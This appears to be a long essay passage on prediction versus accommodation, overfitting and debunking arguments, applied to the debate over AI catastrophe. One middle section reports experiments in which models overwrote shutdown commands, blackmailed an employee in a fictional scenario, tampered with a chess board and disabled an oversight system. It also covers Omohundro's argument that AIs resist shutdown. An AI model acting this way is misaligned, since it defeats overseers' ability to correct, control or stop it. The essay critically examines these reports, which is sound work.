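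Ronald Giere took the opposite view, that data used to build a theory can't support it at all, because they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, finds that 620 are black, and only then proposes that about 62 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them.

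Howson's example refutes Giere. Most philosophers who still favour prediction hold a milder view, "weak predictivism", which treats successful prediction as a sign of some other good feature of the theory. Patrick Maher's version concerns the method that produced the theory. One person watches 99 coin tosses that show no pattern, recites them, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down the same hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. We should trust the second person far more about the last toss. The chance of guessing all 99 correctly is about 1 in 630 billion billion billion, so this person almost certainly has some way of knowing the results.

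Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The two people then seem about equally credible, because anyone can see the pattern that ties the last toss to the others. So the prediction in the original example was informative only because we couldn't see what connected the results. This is screening off again, since a reader who can inspect the good feature directly no longer needs the order of events as a clue to it.

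### A straight line and a polynomial

Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) identifies overfitting as the problem that matters most in practice. Real data contain errors, and an overfitted theory matches those errors as well as the underlying pattern, so it does badly on new data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already known, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

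Suppose the true relation between two quantities is *y* = 2*x*, and each measurement of *y* may be off by 1. Six measurements, at *x* = 1 to 6, give 3, 3, 6, 9, 9 and 12. The best-fitting straight line is roughly *y* = 0.4 + 1.89*x*, and it misses the points by 0.7 on average. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, explains that for any *n* such points, a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 passes through all of them, errors included. These six points need a fifth-degree polynomial, which has six adjustable numbers.

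| | Measured | Straight line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss on the six old points | | 0.7 | 0 |
| New point at *x* = 3.5 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| New point at *x* = 5.5 | 12 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| New point at *x* = 7 | 13 | 13.6 | 42 |
| Average miss on the three new points | | 0.6 | 10.9 |

The polynomial's predictions are only somewhat worse than the line's between the old points, but they become absurd one step beyond them. Arguments about AI systems more capable than any that exist all have to extrapolate beyond the existing evidence.

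Nobody needed the new points to prefer the line. Hitchcock and Sober use a score called the Akaike Information Criterion, which charges a theory for its flexibility:

score = log P(data, given the best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable parameters

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the first term falls by half the sum of the squared misses. That sum is 3.8 for the line and 0 for the polynomial. Leaving out a constant that both share, the line scores −1.9 − 2, or −3.9, and the polynomial scores 0 − 6, or −6. The line is the better choice because its score is higher.

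Hitchcock and Sober then imagine Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie, who sees all the data before she builds hers. If we know both theories and can compute their scores, it doesn't matter which data each woman saw before building her theory. If we don't know the theories or how the women arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. Some accommodation is also harmless. When Marsha measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide, the fact that she measured first is no objection to her conclusion.

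The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a model's flexibility. Williamson points out that a wave with three adjustable numbers can match all sorts of data if it oscillates fast enough, while a cubic curve has four and is much less flexible. Some very large machine-learning models fit noisy data exactly and still do well on new cases, a puzzle that *What is overfitting* (2021) connects to the debate over accommodation. The danger is being able to fit nearly anything, and theories stated in words can do this too. Phrases such as "sufficiently advanced", "soon" and "unless someone prevents it" are adjustable parameters, but nobody penalizes a theory for each one it uses.

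### Severe tests and the likelihood principle

Deborah Mayo's account of testing also separates good accommodation from bad. She holds that a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. If a teacher calculates the average of her class's exam scores, her claim about the average is bound to fit the scores, but it could not have fitted them if it were false, so it passes the most severe test possible.

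Mayo's contrasting case is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some would probably appear by chance. If 100 pairs had no real connection, and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, at least one would look significant 99.4 per cent of the time. An investigator who looks through the results and then announces a link has not tested it severely. Mayo therefore defends a rule against hypotheses that researchers construct after the trial.

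Her rule counts the investigator's procedure as part of the evidence, which contradicts the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the evidence for one hypothesis over another depends only on how probable each makes the data that actually occurred. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. If the experimenter planned to toss it twelve times, a fair coin would give nine or more heads 7.3 per cent of the time. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the figure is 3.3 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the result is significant evidence against a fair coin only under the second plan, though the tosses are identical. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle ignores the plan, because under either one these tosses are 4.8 times as probable with a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time as with a fair coin.

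The likelihood principle seems right about the coin, where we know all the data and both hypotheses. Its defenders can also explain what is wrong with the announcement about nail-biting. The investigator chose one link out of many, so a reader should ask how probable it was that such a search would find some link. There was also little reason to expect that particular link beforehand. But a reader seldom knows how many links the investigator examined, or how plausible each one was. Mayo's rule protects readers who lack that information.

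Preregistration helps readers tell which came first, because researchers publicly record their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before they collect the data. Registering a silly hypothesis doesn't make it a better one, and researchers may still explore their data if they say that they are doing so. Preregistration can't stop a scientist who already has the results from registering a hypothesis that fits them. Dellsén adds that people who have committed themselves to a hypothesis have a motive to manipulate data in its favour, whereas someone who builds the hypothesis afterwards has no need to. It is therefore better if the person who makes the prediction does not run the test.

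### What Omohundro predicted

Researchers have recently reported AI models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down, and people worried about AI often cite these reports as confirmation of arguments made long before the models existed. One of the best known is by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would try to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, "unless explicitly counteracted".

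*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, applies the argument to a chess-playing robot. Omohundro said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He reasoned that a robot that is off plays no chess. His argument didn't depend on whether engineers built the robot from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from his website, goes further. If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will adopt the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist.

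This was a risky prediction. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to object. At least one critic made the opposite prediction in writing. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argued that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves it searches, and that it was "impossible by definition" for such a program to pursue the goal by acting on the outside world.

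### What the tests found

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reviews experiments from published reports. In one experiment, models received an order to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions forbade it. In a fictional scenario, a model blackmailed an employee after learning of his affair from an email. Other models, playing chess against the powerful program Stockfish, occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told they couldn't win by normal play.

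Omohundro can't have fitted his argument to these results, which came more than fifteen years later. The chess result is very close to his example, and it counts against his Utrecht critic, at least for AI agents that can edit files. Stockfish, which does search only chess moves, didn't tamper with the board. So the core of his argument, that a system with a goal may resist whatever stands in its way, deserves some credit as a successful prediction.

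Omohundro's argument deserves less credit for its details. He expected AI systems to rewrite themselves, state their goals as explicit utility functions (numerical scores for every outcome), and come to behave like the rational agents of economics. The tested models did none of this. People now usually say that language models acquire such tendencies in training, but that explanation was added later.

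The philosopher John Worrall denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself, but he explains what evidence supports when it is used to fill in a theory's details. For example, the theory that light is a wave doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the theory with that wavelength filled in, but only if there are independent reasons to think that light is a wave. Similarly, evidence that models resist shutdown may help researchers work out how and when drives appear, but Omohundro gets no extra credit for the answers, because he had left those questions open.

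He also qualified his prediction in two ways that made it harder to refute than his robot example suggests. "Sufficiently advanced" doesn't specify a level of ability, so years of obedient chess programs did not count against him. "Unless explicitly counteracted" covers any model that lets itself be shut down, since companies train their models to comply. He wrote both phrases in advance, so they aren't excuses invented later. He expected these drives in almost every powerful system, whereas the tests found only that models sometimes misbehave.

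Models may instead be copying the many human schemes in the text they learn from, as Summerfield and colleagues note. Some of that text is probably about robots that refuse to be switched off, and it perhaps includes Omohundro's own writing. If so, his prediction may have helped cause the behaviour it predicted.

Suppose a reader starts with equal confidence in three views: that goals lead AI systems to protect themselves, that models imitate human scheming, and that AI never steps outside its assigned task. The reader thinks occasional resistance to shutdown had an 80 per cent chance of appearing under the first view, 50 per cent under the second and 5 per cent under the third. After tests find such resistance, the reader's confidence in the three views should be about 59, 37 and 4 per cent. The results nearly eliminate the view that AI stays within its task, but they barely help the reader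 choose between Omohundro's explanation, which is the first view, and imitation.

Summerfield and colleagues doubt that the experiments show even as much as their titles suggest. They compare the experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers collected impressive anecdotes and seldom asked what else could explain them. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that trainers were unknowingly prompting him. Nim's longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, repeatedly asked for an orange, and he may have just kept signing until he got what he wanted.

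Some tests of AI have the same weakness. In one, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered, then gave it an opportunity to disable a system for overseeing it. A model that was only following instructions might also have disabled the system, so in Mayo's terms this was not a severe test of whether models scheme of their own accord. The shutdown experiment was more severe, because some models disobeyed an explicit instruction. But they had also been told to finish the maths problems, and may have been confused about which instruction took priority.

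A better experiment would vary whether the shutdown interferes with the task. If Omohundro is right about why models resist, a model should resist while it still has problems to solve, but not after it has finished. If models are copying stories about rebellious machines, their resistance should depend more on how closely the situation resembles such a story. Supporters of each explanation could register their predictions beforehand, and someone with no stake in either could run the test.

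### Is the argument for doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues make a version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to act friendly, and then insisted that their theory had been compatible with both all along. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and say that this behaviour looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do everything on the list.

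People who expect doom often reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will beat an amateur without being able to predict its next ten moves. But we can predict that because Stockfish has a long record of winning, and superintelligent AI has no such record. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually also predict where it will be next month. A theory detailed enough to make doom nearly certain should likewise make distinctive predictions about the years before it.

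Another reply is that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to both sides. Suppose the pessimist expects AI to become more capable and mostly behave well until it is strong enough to take over, and the optimist expects the same without the takeover. Then nothing that happens before that point can favour either view.

This reply is mostly right, but a catastrophe would refute the claim that none will ever happen, whereas no number of safe years can strictly refute the claim that one eventually will. Safe years can still count against the second claim if the pessimist says how soon to expect a catastrophe. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance in each year after AI reaches a stated level of ability, and another thinks the chance is practically zero. The chance of ten safe years is 35 per cent on the first view and almost 100 per cent on the second. After ten safe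 years, a reader who started out thinking the two views equally likely should give the first a probability of about 26 per cent. If the pessimist never names a level or a rate, safe years can't lower confidence in the claim in this way, and the years before a catastrophe can't raise it either.

A claim that nobody can yet test may still be true. If Barnett and colleagues have the history right, they have shown that recent events give little support to near-certainty about doom. Their complaint has much less force against someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent because nobody knows how such systems will behave.

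### Testing the optimists' forecasts

Barnett and colleagues' own theory of "human drives" does no better. Humans blackmail, flatter and cheat, but they also tell the truth and give away their money, so a theory that AI systems will behave like some human or other fits almost any behaviour that isn't truly bizarre, much as the fifth-degree polynomial fitted all six points. Barnett and colleagues also proposed it to explain misbehaviour that had already happened.

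They also point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems. This fits their view that engineers can make AI safe by correcting one version after another. But they cite this progress after the fact, and Omohundro's argument also allows for it, because fixing problems is a way of counteracting drives. They also don't say how often a model would have to misbehave before its misbehavior no longer counted as "rare".

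Some of their claims would be easier to prove wrong. They write that the most plausible future dangers have direct precedents in today's systems, such as flattery and gaming a reward. A serious failure of a kind that no earlier model had shown would count against that. They also expect a long period in which AI can resist control only in some circumstances. A sudden jump from harmless to uncontrollable systems would count heavily against their theory, though people might not survive to record it.

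Both sides could take more risk by agreeing on a shutdown test now and forecasting how the next generation of models will do. Suppose optimists give a 90 per cent chance that the models will resist shutdown in fewer than one run in a hundred, and pessimists give it 30 per cent. If the models do resist that rarely, the result favours the optimists by 3 to 1. If they resist more often, it favours the pessimists by 7 to 1, because the optimists were more confident in their forecast. Anyone who agreed to the test and wanted to cite misbehaviour as support for their view would also have to accept good behaviour as evidence against it.

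## Explaining away belief in AI danger or AI safety

People who disagree about AI often try to explain why the other side believes what it does instead of testing its forecasts. An optimist may say that fear of AI is the old religious fear of the end of the world, while a pessimist may say that engineers dismiss the danger because their salaries depend on doing so.

Neither remark attacks an argument. To attack the argument from cars and planes, a critic has to deny one of its premises or deny that the premises support the conclusion. The remark about salaries does neither. The critic who makes it hopes we will conclude that the engineers would think AI safe even if it weren't.

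A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold a belief without relying on the belief being true. Ward cites Sigmund Freud, who held that people believe good is rewarded and evil punished after death because of memories of childhood helplessness. Freud concluded that they were not justified in believing this.

### What the explanation has to show

A successful debunking explanation has this form:

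1. People believe a claim because of some cause.
2. The cause would have led them to believe the claim whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore, the fact that they believe it is not evidence that it is true.

In terms of likelihoods, the second line means that

P(people believe the claim, if it is true) = P(people believe the claim, if it is false)

Finding the cause of a belief isn't enough to debunk it, because every belief has causes. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, saying "you only fear AI because you read a book about it" doesn't debunk the fear if the book's arguments are good.

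Debunking can also be partial. Suppose that researchers who follow the evidence have an 80 per cent chance of believing in AI danger if the danger is real and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that one such researcher believes in the danger should become 80 per cent confident. Now suppose that 30 per cent of researchers would believe in it either way, because they grew up on films about killer robots, and the rest follow the evidence. The probability that a randomly chosen researcher believes in the danger is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.86, if it is real, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, if it isn't. Learning that such a researcher believes in it should make the reader 66 per cent confident. If 90 per cent of researchers would believe in it either way, the reader should be 52 per cent confident.

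As with Klement's wishful thinkers, the figure never drops below the reader's initial 50 per cent, no matter how many researchers' beliefs the films explain.

### What the believer should do

White distinguishes two ways in which learning the cause of a belief might affect the believer. Sometimes the believer discovers that the belief was never justified, as when a patient learns that her belief that Smith murdered Jones is an after-effect of a coma. In other cases, the belief was reasonable until the believer learned its cause.

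White doubts that debunking works as often as people suppose. People usually think AI is dangerous because of something about AI. A debunking explanation would take away their reason if it were just that they hold this opinion and their opinions are usually caused by the facts, but people seldom reason like that about their own views. An exception is someone who has forgotten the details and says only "I looked into this years ago and was convinced". That person is relying on the history of the belief, so a debunking explanation can seriously weaken their reason for holding it.

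White also imagines a party whose host, Adam, checks whether each guest believes a certain claim and lets in only those who do. Adam's rule explains why everyone in the room agrees, but not why any particular guest believes the claim, so it gives that guest no reason to doubt the claim. The same is true of a conference on AI danger that attracts only worried people, or an AI company that attracts only unworried ones. An outsider should treat the agreement as weaker evidence, but someone inside may still have good reasons for their belief.

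In *Irrelevant Influences*, the philosopher Katia Vavova (2018) proposes a rule for people who learn that upbringing or some other irrelevant factor has affected their beliefs. They should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is "independent" if it doesn't depend on the belief in dispute. For example, an engineer who learns that her salary may have affected her view of AI safety can't reply that her judgment must be fine because AI is safe, but she can point to her record of forecasting how earlier models would behave. The rule doesn't require people to lose confidence merely because they can't prove their own reliability, since nobody can do that without relying on some of their own judgments.

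Vavova's rule is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because we can't yet check anyone's answers. Growing up on robot films is a reason to think someone is mistaken only if people who grew up on them tend to get such questions wrong. A critic could look at how those people judged earlier technologies, but would have to argue that AI is a similar case.

A debunking explanation also fails against anyone who has reasons that don't depend on the cause. Take a woman who would have given AI danger a 20 per cent chance, but whose confidence a frightening film raised to 60 per cent. She later reads about models that resisted being shut down, which she considers three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, and ends up at 82 per cent. When a friend points out the influence of the film, she should remove its effect and keep the effect of the tests. That gives odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 3,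 or 43 per cent. Staying at 82 would ignore the friend's point, and returning to 20 would throw away evidence that had nothing to do with the film. (She should also check whether the film made her overrate the tests.)

### Bulverism

The British writer C. S. Lewis made fun of debunking in a 1940s essay called "Bulverism". He invented a man named Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother told his father that he said so because he was a man. The boy realised that there is no need to refute an opponent, because one can assume that he is wrong and then explain how he came to be so silly.

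Lewis held that we must show *that* someone is wrong before explaining *why*. If I think I have a large bank balance, you can only find out whether this is wishful thinking by checking the figures. My psychology is relevant only if my arithmetic is wrong, in which case my wishes may explain the mistake. Lewis also noticed that each side can explain away the other's beliefs. A critic of religion can say that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven, and a believer can reply that modern people have every reason to hope that nobody will judge them.

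Lewis's rule is right for arguments we can check, but too strict for claims we have to take on trust. If I can't see the accounts, I should care whether the person who did the sums is a wishful thinker. Ward's defence of what he calls genealogical critiques, which criticise beliefs by tracing their origins, applies to these cases.

Ward first gives up the ambitious kind of critique, which aims to show that a claim is false. Like Klement, he points out that this would require evidence that beliefs with such an origin are usually false. His example is Jason, who correctly believes that the cube root of 27 is 3, but only because he hit his head as a child.

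Ward's modest critique is meant only to show that a claim has less support than the person making it thinks, because that person may have accepted one of the premises uncritically. It applies to particular people and premises, and it leaves open whether someone else could give a sound argument for the same conclusion. For example, Ward thinks that if a drug company paid for a study, we should look harder at the methods but may not infer that the results are wrong.

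An ambitious critique of an AI company would be that its engineers call the new model safe because they are paid to, so it isn't safe. A critic making a modest critique would point out that the safety case depends on the engineers' assurance that the model can't get out of its test environment, and ask for someone else to check. The modest critique respects Lewis's rule because it doesn't assume that anyone is wrong. It loses its force if the check confirms the assurance.

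### How often people explain each other away

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) collects arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. It covers almost all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their work and made the final decision.

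The models sorted the premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also added premises that guests had left unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 209 concerned human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired each optimistic chain of reasoning with every pessimistic one from a different person, and judged that 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs had incompatible conclusions. They then looked for the root of each conflict, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else.

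| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Koçak and colleagues' catalogue of arguments about catastrophe includes some in which guests explain the other side's beliefs, though the researchers make no claims themselves about why anyone argues as they do. On the optimistic side, guests trace fear of AI to fiction and culture in two chains of reasoning, trace it to the status anxiety of male scientists in a third, and compare it to a new religion in a fourth. In six chains on the pessimistic side, guests attribute the other side's beliefs to complacency or denial.

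Optimists used four such chains, compared with 87 optimistic conclusions, and pessimists used six, compared with 106 pessimistic conclusions. That is about one for every twenty on each side. The six may overstate how often pessimists used debunking, because the catalogue groups motivated denial with simple failure to imagine the danger. It also wouldn't include passing insults, and people are probably ruder on social media than in a three-hour interview. Still, neither camp on this podcast relied much on explaining the other away, and they did so at similar rates.

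The table also suggests that debunking could settle little. Most of the root disagreements are about what AI will do and about cause and effect, and we can't resolve either kind by explaining someone's motives. But people's wishes probably affect their forecasts more than their reports of current facts, because nobody can correct a forecast until later.

### Why people might believe in the danger anyway

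The religious explanation is probably the most familiar. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) mentions that people mock the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which runaway technological progress transforms human life, as "the rapture of the geeks". Grba adds that in many stories about superintelligence, one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning.

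However, a belief's resemblance to religion doesn't show that religious feeling caused it. Descriptions of nuclear war also resemble the Book of Revelation, but nuclear weapons are real. Sometimes the comparison is an objection to the argument itself. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that fears of AI catastrophe amount to religious speculation because they contain no testable hypotheses. Someone worried about AI could answer that objection by producing a test, whatever anyone's religious feelings.

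Science fiction is a more plausible cause. Grba points out that it has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, and that some college courses use it to introduce students to AI. On this explanation, people have watched so many robot takeovers that they can easily imagine one, and they mistake that ease for likelihood. If so, the people who have seen or read the most such fiction should be the most afraid, which researchers could check. Fiction can also have the opposite effect, since some people dismiss the danger because it reminds them of a silly film.

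The guest who blamed male status anxiety reasoned that leading men in science are used to being the cleverest people around, so a cleverer machine threatens their identity. In Koçak and colleagues' data, after allowing for profession and date, the odds of a pessimistic rather than neutral conclusion were about 44 per cent lower for women than for men. This fits the explanation, but it is a crude check, because the figure covers every AI topic on the podcast, including privacy and jobs, and the guests were not a random sample. The explanation also isn't very specific, since the same threat might just as well lead a proud scientist to insist that machines will never be clever.

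The economist Robin Hanson has argued that much fear of AI is really fear of the future. In his view, our distant human descendants may also have strange values and push aside much of what we care about, and people who find this disturbing attach the feeling to AI because AI makes the change seem close. His explanation could account for unease that would exist even if AI were unlikely to kill anyone. But it also raises a question about values that psychology can't answer, namely whether it would be bad for beings very unlike us to replace us.

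Finally, some critics say that the idea of inevitable doom spreads because it is gripping. They point out that believers hardly changed their minds when AI turned out to need enormous data centres, rather than a computer in somebody's basement, and to grasp human values fairly easily. This argument is better than most debunking because it addresses whether people would hold the belief regardless of the facts. But it works only against people who worried partly because they expected AI to run on a basement computer or fail to grasp human values. Someone who always thought that AI would understand what we want and not care had less reason to change their mind.

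Grba uses many of these causes, along with funding from technology entrepreneurs and the narrow social background of researchers, to explain both catastrophic and utopian predictions. If the same causes produce both, we can't use them to judge which is closer to the truth. Grba's objections to particular arguments are more useful. For example, he complains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. A defender of Bostrom would have to answer this objection even if science fiction had no influence on beliefs about AI.

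### Why people might dismiss the danger anyway

When people explain why others dismiss AI danger, they most often point to money. Koçak and colleagues found that, again across all AI topics, people with technical jobs in industry had about 46 per cent lower odds than academics of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion. Business leaders had about 51 per cent higher odds than academics of reaching an optimistic rather than a neutral one.

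Salaries could cause such a difference, but so could pessimists avoiding or leaving these jobs. People in industry may also know something reassuring that academics don't. The salary explanation also doesn't easily explain why some AI companies warn of catastrophe. Grba attributes those warnings to self-interest, since the leading companies go on to argue that only well-run companies like themselves should be licensed to build the most advanced systems. That may be true, but if a critic explains both reassurance and alarm by profit, no statement from a company could contradict the explanation.

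Dread is another explanation, since people who find the thought of extinction unbearable may persuade themselves that it can't happen, then look for reasons. People who feel no dread may still engage in wishful thinking because they prefer good news. Psychologists have studied related habits. Presson and Benassi's 1996 review of 53 experiments found much evidence for the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over events. Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found that people come to like things just by encountering them repeatedly, which might make developers fond of a system they have worked on for a year.

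None of those experiments was about AI, and it isn't obvious how their results would apply to it. Much of the work on optimism bias, for example, compares people's estimates of their own risk of cancer or a car accident with their estimates for their peers. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, no one would fare better than their peers. The bias fits better with an engineer who thinks that rival companies' systems are dangerous but that their own is under control.

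Professional pride could make researchers reluctant to admit that their life's work may be harmful. But it could also make them exaggerate the harm, because an invention that can threaten the world must be important.

Yudkowsky and Soares briefly offer an explanation of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI wouldn't bring about a world full of flourishing people, because such a world is not the most efficient way to fulfil the AI's strange purposes. They write that they could end the chapter there, but have found over decades that this "bitter pill" is hard to swallow. In *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?* (2025), the forum user enfascination objected that this treats disagreement as emotional avoidance. Another user, Cole Wyeth, replied that no rule forbids pointing out that someone may be biased, and that the book goes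 on to give more detailed arguments. In response, enfascination said the problem was expecting *only* motivated disagreement.

Both have a point, since the remark about the pill doesn't support the premise but doesn't weaken the later arguments either. A third user, Archimedes, wrote the most useful comment. Archimedes thought it almost true by definition that human flourishing wouldn't be the *most* efficient way to serve alien purposes, and asked whether it might still be compatible with some of them. According to Archimedes, the book's answer is that it might be, but that flourishing is a narrow target we are very unlikely to hit by luck.

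### When both camps have a story

A critic could probably find a way to explain away the beliefs of anyone in this dispute. Suppose the critic can choose from ten possible explanations, such as religion, salary and pride, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of seeming to fit a given person by coincidence. The chance that at least one seems to fit is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Finding a plausible explanation for an opponent's belief is therefore almost no evidence that the explanation is true.

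Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks whether, and how often, people can rationally keep a belief by attributing biases to those who disagree with it. Suppose Ann thinks AI is dangerous, Bob thinks it isn't, and each independently gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who starts at even odds should stay there after hearing both.

If Bob is biased and right only 60 per cent of the time, while Ann is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds of danger become (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or 2.7 to 1, and confidence in the danger should be 73 per cent. But if Ann is as biased as Bob and also right only 60 per cent of the time, confidence should return to 50 per cent. Showing that Bob is biased therefore supports Ann's view only if she is less biased than he is.

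*Bias Defended* argues that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist doubts raised by disagreement. That seems right, but believers usually can't tell whether they are biased. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, and call this the bias blind spot. Ann and Bob are each likely to do the calculation with 80 per cent for themselves and 60 for the other, and each will be reassured by the result.

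In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi describes a kind of belief that is especially open to bias. Being wrong about it does the individual almost no harm, other people judge the individual for holding it, and the evidence is extensive and complicated. Joshi mainly has political beliefs in mind, and reports that political knowledge seems to make partisans' reasoning worse. Most people's beliefs about AI catastrophe fit this description, whether they believe in the danger or doubt it. A commentator's view of superintelligence will hardly affect whether it arrives, but it may lose the commentator friends. An engineer who decides whether to release a model is in a different position, because a mistake could have serious consequences.

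If both stories are partly true, opinions can still carry some information, but it becomes hard to extract. Imagine 100 researchers. Sixty have fixed views, and some of these would be worried about AI whatever the facts while the rest would never be worried. The other 40 follow the evidence, so 30 of them will be worried if the danger is real and 10 if it isn't.

| Researchers whose views are fixed | Total worried if the danger is real | Total worried if it isn't |
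|---|---|---|
| 20 always worried, 40 never worried | 50 | 30 |
| 40 always worried, 20 never worried | 70 | 50 |

A survey that finds 50 worried researchers would indicate real danger if the top row is correct and no danger if the bottom row is. If someone doesn't know how many people each debunking story fits and thinks the two rows are equally likely, they learn nothing from the number.

Debunking both camps' beliefs takes us back to whatever we should have believed without anyone's opinion, and we then have to look at the arguments and the tests. It doesn't support the midpoint between the camps, such as a figure of 45 per cent when worried people put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent and unworried people put it at a tenth of 1 per cent. Declining to take a view can also be biased. *Bias Defended* discusses biased suspension of judgment, and the motives for it might include wanting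 to seem moderate or to avoid offending colleagues on either side.

### How people respond to attacks on motive

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested how much damage is done by ad hominem attacks, which target a person rather than what the person says. In two experiments, one with college students and one with adults from across the United States, participants read scientific claims, each accompanied by a criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both, and rated their attitudes towards the claims.

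Attacks on a scientist could lower people's opinion of their claim as much as criticism of the evidence did. Alleging a conflict of interest did about as much damage as alleging fraud.

The participants weren't clearly wrong to respond equally to the two kinds of attack. They couldn't examine the research, so they were relying on the scientist's word, and both kinds of attack gave them a reason not to. Treating a conflict of interest like fraud is harder to defend. As in the earlier drug trial example, a favourable sponsored trial is still some evidence that a drug works, whereas a faked trial is none. By that standard, people who react equally to both are overreacting to the conflict of interest.

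Other experiments make people look more sensible. In *Because Hitler Did It!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) studied the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler supported it. By the rules of probability, the strength of this argument depends on how much more likely Hitler was to support a bad policy than a good one. If he had supported 80 per cent of bad policies and 40 per cent of good ones, for example, his support would double the odds that a policy was bad.

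In two of their three experiments, Harris and colleagues asked participants to estimate the relevant probabilities and used these estimates to calculate how convincing the argument should be. In the third, they told participants how often the person had supported good and bad policies. The calculations predicted people's ratings well, without any numbers being adjusted to improve the fit. So people gave a bad person's support roughly the weight that their own beliefs implied, rather than treating it as decisive or irrelevant.

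In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) measured how much attacks on a speaker's character changed people's belief in the speaker's conclusion. People did change their minds, and how much depended heavily on whether the attack was relevant to the claim. Earlier researchers had instead asked people whether such attacks were reasonable moves in a discussion, and people often said they weren't. Some theorists had concluded that people treat an ad hominem attack as a breach of the rules and disregard it. Bhatia and Oaksford doubted that jurors could ignore evidence of a witness's bad character even if a judge told them to.

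These experiments suggest that people usually react to attacks on motive in the right direction and distinguish relevant attacks from irrelevant ones, but may overreact to conflicts of interest. None of the experiments tested the situation that matters most here, where someone has a long argument to read and could check much of it.

People can also underreact to a source's unreliability, as participants in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues did when nobody told them that their adviser was consistently wrong. Because an accusation about motives takes seconds to understand and a flaw in an argument about AI may take days to find, readers are likely to hear a lot about the motives of the people in this dispute and miss flaws that matter more.

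## How to tell whether an argument was built from its conclusion

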